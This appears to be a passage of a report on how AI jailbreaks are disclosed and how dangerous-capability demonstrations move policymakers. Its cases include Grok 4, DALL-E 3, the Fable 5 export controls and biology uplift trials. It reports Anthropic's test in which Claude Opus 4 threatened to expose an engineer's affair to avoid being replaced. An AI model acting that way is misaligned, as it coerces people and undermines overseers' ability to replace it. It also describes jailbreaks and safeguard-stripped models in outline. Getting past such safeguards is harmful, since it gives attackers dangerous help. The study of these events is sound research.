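In July 2025 an anonymous tester tried a faster route. The tester examined xAI's model Grok 4 in the two days after its release on 9 July, and within days posted online that it had no meaningful safeguards and would help with chemical weapons, drugs, terrorist propaganda and suicide. The post included some of the requests and short extracts from the model's reasoning, but left out the weapons instructions.

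On 15 July the tester added that xAI had introduced simple filters for some chemical, biological and self-harm requests, and that these did not stop any of the behaviour described in the post. The next day the tester spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and passed on more information, but saw no further changes.

This was a much quicker response than Barton-Cooper got three months later, but the post was only one of several embarrassments for xAI that week. An earlier version of Grok had recently praised Hitler, and the company had apologised. An Anthropic researcher called Grok 4's missing safety report "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI was also changing Grok 4's instructions after noticing other bad behaviour. It might have added the filters without the post, either because of this wider criticism or because it had already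 planned to.

The contact with the safety staff is better evidence that the post had an effect, since they probably had little other reason to talk to this tester. The contact still may not have made the model safer. xAI later said that Grok 4 robustly refused harmful requests, but a fair comparison would require running the same tests before and after each change.

The tester seems to have published without first reporting the problem privately, since the post mentions no earlier report. Waiting a week or two to publish the weapons answers would have done little harm, and might have given xAI time to block them before more people knew how easy they were to get. The tester could still have warned families about the self-harm answers at once.

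### What did Shane Jones's letters change?

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, moved from private reports to public ones over about three months. In early December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft also used in its products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, which he did. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the generator. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

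At the end of January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State. Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had just spread online, so politicians were already paying attention to AI images. Microsoft and OpenAI said the technique he had reported did not get past their safety systems.

On 6 March he published letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He said Microsoft's image tool, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexual images even in response to harmless requests. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, or at least stop describing its app as suitable for all ages. In the letters he described the kinds of images but left out his method for getting around the safeguards. He had less need to keep the harmless requests secret, since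 ordinary users could come across the same images by accident.

CNBC covered the letters the same day. Two days later it reported that Microsoft had blocked some of the requests that produced the images, though others still worked. Copilot Designer stayed available, and the FTC confirmed it had received its letter but did not say what it would do.

Jones had complained less publicly for three months, but Microsoft made changes quickly once the press covered the story, which suggests that the coverage mattered. But CNBC had also asked Microsoft about particular prompts, and blocking those was the easiest way to deal with the story. Jones got some of the images blocked, but not the withdrawal he had asked for. Whistleblower laws protect some employees in his position, but usually not outsiders like the Grok 4 tester.

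Both companies first responded by filtering particular requests. A developer can add such filters quickly and point to them when talking to journalists, whereas making a model reliably refuse a whole class of dangerous requests takes longer. Someone who publishes a handful of examples may therefore get only those examples fixed. Publishing how often a model fails across many requests would make it harder for a company to stop there, because blocking a few requests would barely change the failure rate.

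Companies can also deny a public claim. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a June 2026 dispute in which neither side provided much evidence that others could reproduce. The article notes that such claims have no established formal disclosure process comparable to the CVE system for software flaws. An independent expert who could see the evidence in confidence would help more than further public statements.

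### What do researchers who build AI hackers disclose?

Published work on dangerous AI abilities shows what researchers normally do before they publish, though most of it is not meant to force anyone to act. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents able to carry out cyberattacks largely by themselves. In 31 of them, the researchers acknowledged that someone might misuse their work. Only eight papers described a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the agent or giving defenders specific advice.

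For 21 papers, the researchers published the agent's source code, and for another six they printed prompts used in the attacks. In four papers, they said they had withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons. In the other 23, they did not say whether the code was available.

Nine of the papers described getting around a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Researchers on three other papers did tell developers about dangerous abilities they had seen. Happe and Cito think that getting past safeguards has become so routine that researchers see it as a by-product of their work. In the only paper that reported new software flaws, the researchers said they had told the vendors.

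Happe and Cito could count only what researchers reported in their papers, and some researchers may have contacted a developer without mentioning it. The earliest papers also came out when there were few places to report a jailbreak. Still, notifying the vendor was so normal in software security that researchers usually recorded it. That none of the nine papers mentioned it suggests that researchers had no such habit for AI safeguards.

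The major security conferences now have ethics rules and can reject papers that break them. Several expect researchers to tell vendors about vulnerabilities, but Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will do much about jailbreaks unless the rules explicitly cover them. A conference could ask researchers to state in their papers which developers they told and when. This would take one sentence and produce better evidence about how developers respond.

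### How often is publication a last resort?

Publication is a last resort if the finder has tried a private route that might have worked and has given it a reasonable time. Barton-Cooper easily meets this test, because the report went to xAI's official address and ten months passed before publication. Jones's letter to the FTC also meets it, but his first open letter is more doubtful because it came about two weeks after his original report. The Grok 4 tester does not meet it on the available evidence, nor do the nine papers that described getting around safeguards.

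Vendors received notice of the flaws described in *Whisper Leak* and *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, but both were research papers and would probably have been published whatever the vendors did. The researchers who struggled to reach Anthropic would likely have published anyway too. Waiting for a developer to respond makes publishing such research more responsible, but it does not make publication a last resort.

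Publication therefore seems to have been a real last resort in only a small minority of the cases on record. Nobody has counted the jailbreaks that people post on social media, or how many of those people first tried to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many post on X because the alternative is a permanent NDA. Some probably have no good option left, especially with companies that refuse jailbreak reports, but others post for attention and would do so even if the reporting system were excellent.

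Private notice is not always the right first step. Transluce generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but decides case by case whether to do so for behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation or bad mental health advice. It considers whether the developer can and probably will fix the flaw during the notice period, and whether people could choose a safer product if they knew about it. Someone who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm does not have to wait for the company to ignore a private report before warning the public.

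Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak and gets no reply from the company can take several steps before publishing the full text. They can send the report to CERT/CC, a regulator or another developer with the same flaw, and can then announce that the jailbreak exists without explaining how it works. Barton-Cooper and Jones both went public without publishing their methods. A finder who posts a working jailbreak because one company did not reply has usually skipped most of these steps.

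## What happened when a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was taken to the US government?

In June 2026, senior US officials heard about an unpublished jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which researchers at Amazon had found. About a day later, the officials imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every customer. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a stricter filter. The main dates are on the public record, but most accounts of what the company and the government said to each other come from unnamed sources who contradict one another.

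### The launch and Amazon's report

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations for defensive use, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic would route questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8.

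Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards within days. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic also confirmed that the government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

How officials learned of the jailbreak is less certain. The fullest account, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), says that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. The account of the calls comes from two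 unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds, also citing unnamed sources, that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Publicly, Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

The private report may not have been the only cause of alarm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher whose jailbreak claim reportedly worried officials. This may have been the tester known as Pliny the Liberator, who publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that claim. But both Anthropic and the administration's defenders say a report from a trusted partner was the trigger.

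### The shutdown on 12 June

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. An administration official said the two sides had been talking since early that day. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

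Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That was more than four hours after the call its source described, so both accounts leave time for long talks, but they conflict over whether Anthropic had any warning before 1 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script to see when Fable would stop answering, and he lost access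 at 9:59 p.m.

Lutnick apparently intended the models to go offline. An unnamed US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that this would have to happen, and that Lutnick replied that it was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

The legal basis was unusual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick relied partly on a power to stop goods reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He applied it to every foreign person in every country, which had no precedent. The department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

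### How the models came back

On Saturday 13 June, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, publicly blamed Anthropic for the shutdown. On Sunday, security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington. The Commerce Department had planned to meet them on Monday. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. By Thursday, however, Politico had reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

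Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he exempted certain trusted US organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

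It is less clear what happened in the negotiations. An unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that its changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong and still wanted this particular gap closed, but these accounts come from an anonymous official and from Anthropic itself.

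### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic called the finding narrow from the start, meaning that the technique unlocked one kind of behaviour and not the model's full hacking abilities. It later gave other models the tests from Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also reported whether eight models could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

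Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She concluded that Fable had found a flaw, repaired it and tested the repair, which is work that defenders need every day. She told a reporter that Anthropic was not paying her, but the company had chosen her to see the evidence, and she believed that no other outsider had seen it.

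Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. Its signatories agreed that the behaviour was defensive and that other models could match it. They added that the order had taken the best tools away from the people repairing software. More than 120 people had signed when PYMNTS published *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The signatories had relevant expertise, but Moussouris said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter is therefore weak independent evidence about the jailbreak, though it is good evidence of what security professionals thought of the policy.

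The word "defensive" is also only partly accurate. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said officials seemed most alarmed by Fable's ability to write proof-of-concept code, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable to block. At least one result in Amazon's report was therefore close to something Anthropic had meant to prevent, even if a much weaker model could have done the same.

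According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a way around the safeguards between the public and a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. This was the administration's best point, because Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath and outsiders had found a gap in the safeguards within days. Amazon's tests also couldn't show how far the technique might go, since testing a model on flaws that are already known, or that researchers planted themselves, reveals little about whether it would find flaws that nobody else can.

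But that was a reason to run harder tests, which a government laboratory could have done in days. Officials knew of one limited bypass and acted as though it were universal. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the strongest evidence about the technique itself, and it suggests that this jailbreak helped attackers very little.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Sacks said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), Sacks called this "a reasonable safety request" and said that the administration had acted reluctantly. He made the accusation under his own name, but presented it as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so it appears to be second-hand.

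In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's first position was that it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Anthropic's public statement on 12 June fits parts of both accounts, because the company argued that the finding did not justify a recall but also said it was working to restore access.

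Whether the request was reasonable depends on what officials asked for. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, and Anthropic had said so when it launched the model. But no published document contains the demand, and the government lifted the controls without getting such safeguards. Officials may have dropped the demand once they talked to engineers, or anonymous sources may have described a request to fix one jailbreak as a request to prevent them all.

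### What changed afterwards

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence. She was wrong if a fix means stopping one technique, but right that the model would get worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about this within days. The government had obtained a fix for a flaw that gave attackers little, and the fix made Fable less useful to legitimate users.

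Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release
- to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Government testing before release could matter more than the classifier, because officials who have tested a model are less likely to learn about its weaknesses from a telephone call. But Anthropic says the government had already helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that did not prevent the crisis.

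The dispute also led Anthropic to draft a standard for scoring cyber jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are helping to develop it, and Anthropic wants both companies and governments to use it. The most important score is capability gain. If a jailbreak lets attackers do no more than they could with tools they already have, Anthropic would class it as CJS-0, or "Informational", without scoring it further.

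A jailbreak's severity score depends on what it adds to the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would also score zero, so the framework would have given no reason for a recall. Anthropic drafted the framework after losing an argument that it would have decided in the company's favour, which is convenient for Anthropic. Amazon's involvement makes that less suspicious, and it is sensible to measure a jailbreak against existing tools. But the framework is a voluntary draft that covers only cyber jailbreaks, and it does not oblige regulators to do anything.

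Anthropic announced a new public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Such a team could help keep reports from going unanswered, as Barton-Cooper's email to xAI did.

The government's own process changed less. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Jassy had contacted the White House. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review. An unnamed official told Axios that the government had run its own tests but did not say whether it ran them before or after the order.

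### What pressure through a regulator can do

Jassy's call was not activism. Amazon had commercial reasons both for and against making it. The company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so it stood to lose money if the government shut them down. But it also develops competing models, and its cloud customers would suffer if Fable helped attackers. There is no public evidence that any of these interests explains the call. The call may not have been coercive disclosure either, because nobody outside Amazon knows whether Jassy wanted to force Anthropic to act. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls.

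The case still matters to activists because a private report produced far more pressure than the public disclosures aimed at xAI and Microsoft. The Grok 4 tester and Shane Jones went public and got some requests blocked, while Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of two models within about a day, which did not require disclosing anything to attackers. This was almost purely what we call pressure by evidence, applied by an agency that could threaten criminal penalties. Anyone who claims that only a published jailbreak will make a developer act has to explain why a regulator could not.

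Harm still occurred even though the method was kept secret. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in critical software lost it for two weeks or more, just when they expected attackers to be using AI to find such flaws. A finder who goes to a regulator avoids giving attackers the method but may still do great harm to people who had no say in the decision.

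A finder also can't control what the regulator does with the evidence. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although a way around Fable's safeguards is no reason to take a less restricted model away from vetted partners. Officials had other worries about Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, after Anthropic had extended access to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The administration had also fought with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection with that fight, but Senator Mark Warner, who supports controls on some AI exports, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. The jailbreak may have given some officials an opportunity to impose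 restrictions they already wanted.

A published severity standard would have made this harder. Officials would have had to say which level the jailbreak reached and why, and Anthropic could have responded with its tests on other models before the shutdown instead of 18 days later. The signatories of the open letter asked for something similar, including scientific evaluations, rules made through a democratic process and enough time for companies to fix flaws. Without a standard, an official who hears the words "jailbreak" and "cyberweapon" has a strong incentive to order excessive restrictions, because nobody will blame them for an attack that didn't happen.

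Jassy was believed too quickly, which is unlikely to happen to an activist. Most people who report a jailbreak to a regulator should expect something more like the bare acknowledgement that Jones got from the Federal Trade Commission. But the Fable case is a reason to write the report as though officials might act on it the same afternoon. It should state what the model did, whether other models can do it too, what remains untested and what interests the finder has. If the finder wants a repair within 30 days and not a recall, the report should say so, and the finder should send the developer a copy the same day. These steps don't guarantee a measured response. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had tested Opus as well as Fable, and the government imposed the controls anyway.

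## Do demonstrations of dangerous capabilities move policymakers, and are they honest?

Demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities get policymakers' attention, but there is little evidence that they change laws. Some of the best-known demonstrations were less informative than they looked, because they left out how much a person could have done without the AI.

A demonstration can put pressure on a company or regulator without helping attackers. Officials can watch a model produce an attack plan while the presenters keep the prompts and the plan private. Publishing a jailbreak to make the same point would give it to everyone. But the audience of a demonstration has to trust the presenters, because a legislator at a private briefing can't rerun the test and usually can't tell whether the model's answer is correct or repeatable.

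### Who makes demonstrations for officials?

CivAI, a non-profit that two software engineers founded after the launch of ChatGPT, makes fake material about people its audience knows. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes how CivAI uses public information, such as a LinkedIn profile, and publicly available AI tools to produce phishing emails, deepfakes and damaging news articles. In May 2025 it showed legislative staff in California what it could do with the voice and image of Josh Lowenthal, a state assembly member who had agreed to take part. It has also presented to staff at NIST and to state legislators studying AI regulation. CivAI does not recommend particular policies.

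Palisade Research, another Californian non-profit, showed in 2023 that it could strip the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought several research teams to a House office building to show their work to Congress, according to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025).

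The US Department of Homeland Security funds NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. In April 2026 NCITE let House members type questions into "abliterated" models, which are models with their refusal mechanism disabled. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), which reprints a Politico article, says the presenters concealed the models' names. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations, this time inviting all of Congress.

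Developers also brief officials. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings on their latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of its Mythos model finding software flaws. Developers have mixed interests in such demonstrations, because showing that a model is dangerous also shows that it is powerful.

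### What was Anthropic's blackmail experiment?

The best-known demonstration by a developer appeared in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable. It made the threat more often when the emails implied that the new system did not share its values.

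The 84% applies only to that situation. According to the same system card, such extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit from the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on models from several companies. Fortune (2025) quotes its researchers as saying they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Anthropic said in *Agentic Misalignment* that it knew of no such case in real use, and it released the code so that others could repeat the tests.

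In a remark that Willison (2026) posted in March, a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team had wanted a finding it could take to policymakers, one "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about such risks. One employee's remark doesn't settle why the company ran the test, which also had a practical use. By May 2026, Anthropic had traced the blackmail behaviour to science fiction in the model's training data and described a way to correct it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

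A result can be true even if the team wanted to impress policymakers with it, but that motive is a reason to read the number carefully. A team that wants a vivid result has an incentive to choose a scenario that produces one, and the percentage then describes how models behave in that scenario, not in ordinary offices. Anthropic published the setup, so by the usual standards of research it was honest. But an official who hears in a two-minute briefing only that Claude blackmails people 84% of the time will be misinformed, even though the published document is accurate.

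### What have demonstrations changed?

Most of the documented effects are statements and further invitations. Lowenthal called CivAI's presentation "a wake-up call", and a congressional staffer used the same phrase about NCITE's demonstration 16 months later. Representative Don Bacon first learned about abliterated models when he visited NCITE's stations, according to NCITE (2026). NCITE also says that its April session led to the invitation for September. Neither NCITE nor Pluribus News mentions a bill that resulted from a demonstration.

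Half of US states had passed laws on election deepfakes by May 2025, but CivAI probably can't take much credit for them. Real deepfakes were already circulating, and legislators had reason to worry about appearing in one themselves.

A committee aide told CyberScoop that the demonstration of Mythos reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced US models to federal cyber defenders. Garbarino, who had seen what the model could do, made the same argument in June and cited the demonstration as his evidence, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). Showing officials a dangerous capability in the hope of restrictions may therefore persuade them to buy the model instead.

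Real events seem to move Congress more than demonstrations do. In July 2026, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after what Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes as an unprecedented cyber incident. In September, warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed many members, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. That month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee and used as his example an actual attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

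These are only a few cases, and demonstrations may have prepared some members to take the later events seriously. It can also be hard to tell whether the demonstration or the concern came first. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to test whether chatbots would help plan attacks, so she was presumably worried before she saw the results. Nobody seems to have surveyed legislators before and after a demonstration to see whether they changed their minds and for how long. CivAI or NCITE could do this with a one-page questionnaire.

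### Can a demonstration convince an informed sceptic?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that no demonstration will convince some informed sceptics. Someone who understands algorithms can look at the code, the training data and the instructions, and say that of course the model did that. Such an explanation always exists, because software does what its code and inputs lead it to do, and it will feel obvious afterwards even to someone who would have predicted something else. The sceptic can then say that nothing surprising happened and nobody got hurt, so there is no reason to be more worried.

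Knowing why a model blackmails people doesn't make it safe to give that model access to email. The blackmail experiment is easy to dismiss because Anthropic told the model to think about its goals, threatened to replace it and gave it a secret about the person responsible. The later finding about science fiction makes the behaviour even easier to explain. But Byrnes points out that human brains also follow mechanical steps, and nobody considers people harmless for that reason.

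Byrnes still thinks demonstrations are probably worth trying, because people are complacent for different reasons. Some are mistaken about how algorithms behave, and a demonstration can correct them, especially if the presenters can quote someone who confidently predicted the opposite. Others believe that no company would release a dangerous system, or that a government would stop it. A laboratory test of a model gives them no reason to change their minds, because it isn't evidence about companies or governments.

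One reply to Byrnes was that he had only weak demonstrations in mind. The first nuclear test, for example, could presumably have convinced people who doubted that a bomb would work. Byrnes agreed that the right demonstration would persuade some people, but thought others would hold out until an AI had killed somebody.

A sceptic gave a more useful reply, saying he would change his mind if a dangerous tendency appeared naturally, but not if researchers told a model to pursue a goal and it did so. This seems fair, and it suggests that the harder a setup pushes a model towards bad behaviour, the less the behaviour reveals about what the model would do otherwise. Another participant worried about a world in which people gain political power by raising alarms without evidence, because false alarms would then bring as much power as true ones. That is an argument for demonstrations, provided they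 are good enough to help people tell true alarms from false ones.

Most legislators are not informed sceptics, and many who saw NCITE's models were surprised that such models existed. Byrnes's argument matters more once legislators ask experts for a second opinion, because some experts may say the result was ordinary, as security specialists did when the jailbreak of Fable 5 alarmed officials.

### Did the biological demonstrations show what they seemed to?

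In 2023 two exercises connected with Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, persuaded many people that chatbots could help amateurs start a pandemic. In the first, described by Emily Soice and colleagues, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. In the second, by Anjali Gopal and colleagues, participants used a Llama 2 model and a copy with its safeguards removed to look for a way to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The original mostly refused, but the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information.

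Critics objected that neither exercise included a comparison group with only a search engine, so nobody could say how much the chatbots had helped. The students learned a lot in an hour, but they might have learned much of it from published papers and ordinary websites. The exercises also didn't test whether people could make anything with the information they found.

That year Esvelt also helped prepare a demonstration for the White House. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, and it told him which materials to buy. He put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes for a colleague to take to a meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former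 United Nations weapons inspector, who carried a dozen tubes in a small box.

The box showed that a person could obtain the ingredients, which a transcript could not have shown. But that person, Esvelt, was a professional genetic engineer, so the box did not show that a novice could have done the same, or that Esvelt had needed the chatbot.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make such ingredients harder to buy. The box may have helped bring about the order, but biosecurity experts had been asking for better screening for years. It doesn't seem to have led OpenAI to fix the problem permanently. Almost three years later, reporters from The New York Times used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the same virus.

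The newspaper had also collected more than a dozen alarming conversations from scientists, and it withheld the dangerous details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. The companies have as much interest in a low estimate of the danger as campaigners have in a high one. To find out who is right, researchers have to compare people who have the AI with people who don't.

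### What did the controlled trials find?

The most demanding trial took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the work of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. That is about four people compared with five, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

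So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that participants with AI did better at 16 of the 17 smaller steps. The models seem to have helped novices somewhat, but not enough to get many more of them through the whole process.

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. A researcher who ran the trial recalls in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet models of that generation gave beginners no clear advantage in finishing the laboratory work. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* had argued that models can put into words the practical knowledge that such work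 requires. Its evidence included accurate instructions from three 2024 models. The trial suggests that novices need more than accurate instructions.

The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI did substantially better, and on some tasks they outperformed experts, despite the models' safeguards.

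Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts will gain useful help first and could do more harm with it. Some scientists who spoke to The New York Times had a similar worry. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that experienced people find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one, and that some of the chatbots' logistical advice could help them refine a plan. That kind of help would be hard to test safely.

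The 2023 exercises therefore showed that chatbots could explain a great deal of dangerous biology, but they gave no good evidence that amateurs could act on it. Two years later, there was strong evidence that chatbots could help novices with tasks on a computer, but only weak evidence that they could help with laboratory work. The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old and much stronger ones have replaced them, so its result should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

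### What should an honest demonstration include?

An honest demonstration should have a baseline, so that officials can see what the AI adds. NCITE gave the same request to an ordinary model and an abliterated one, and only the ordinary one refused. This shows the effect of safeguards, but not what either model adds to an internet search, and NCITE's account of the September event mentions no such comparison. The presenters could also give a volunteer a search engine and ten minutes with the same question. They should tell Congress if the search does nearly as well.

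The presenters should also disclose the setup, including which model they used, what instructions they gave it, whether anyone had removed its safeguards and how many attempts they made. The number of attempts matters because one dramatic answer might be typical of the model or the best of fifty. They can describe all this without revealing how to get past a safeguard. An expert should also check the answer, because a chatbot can produce a confident-sounding plan that would not work.

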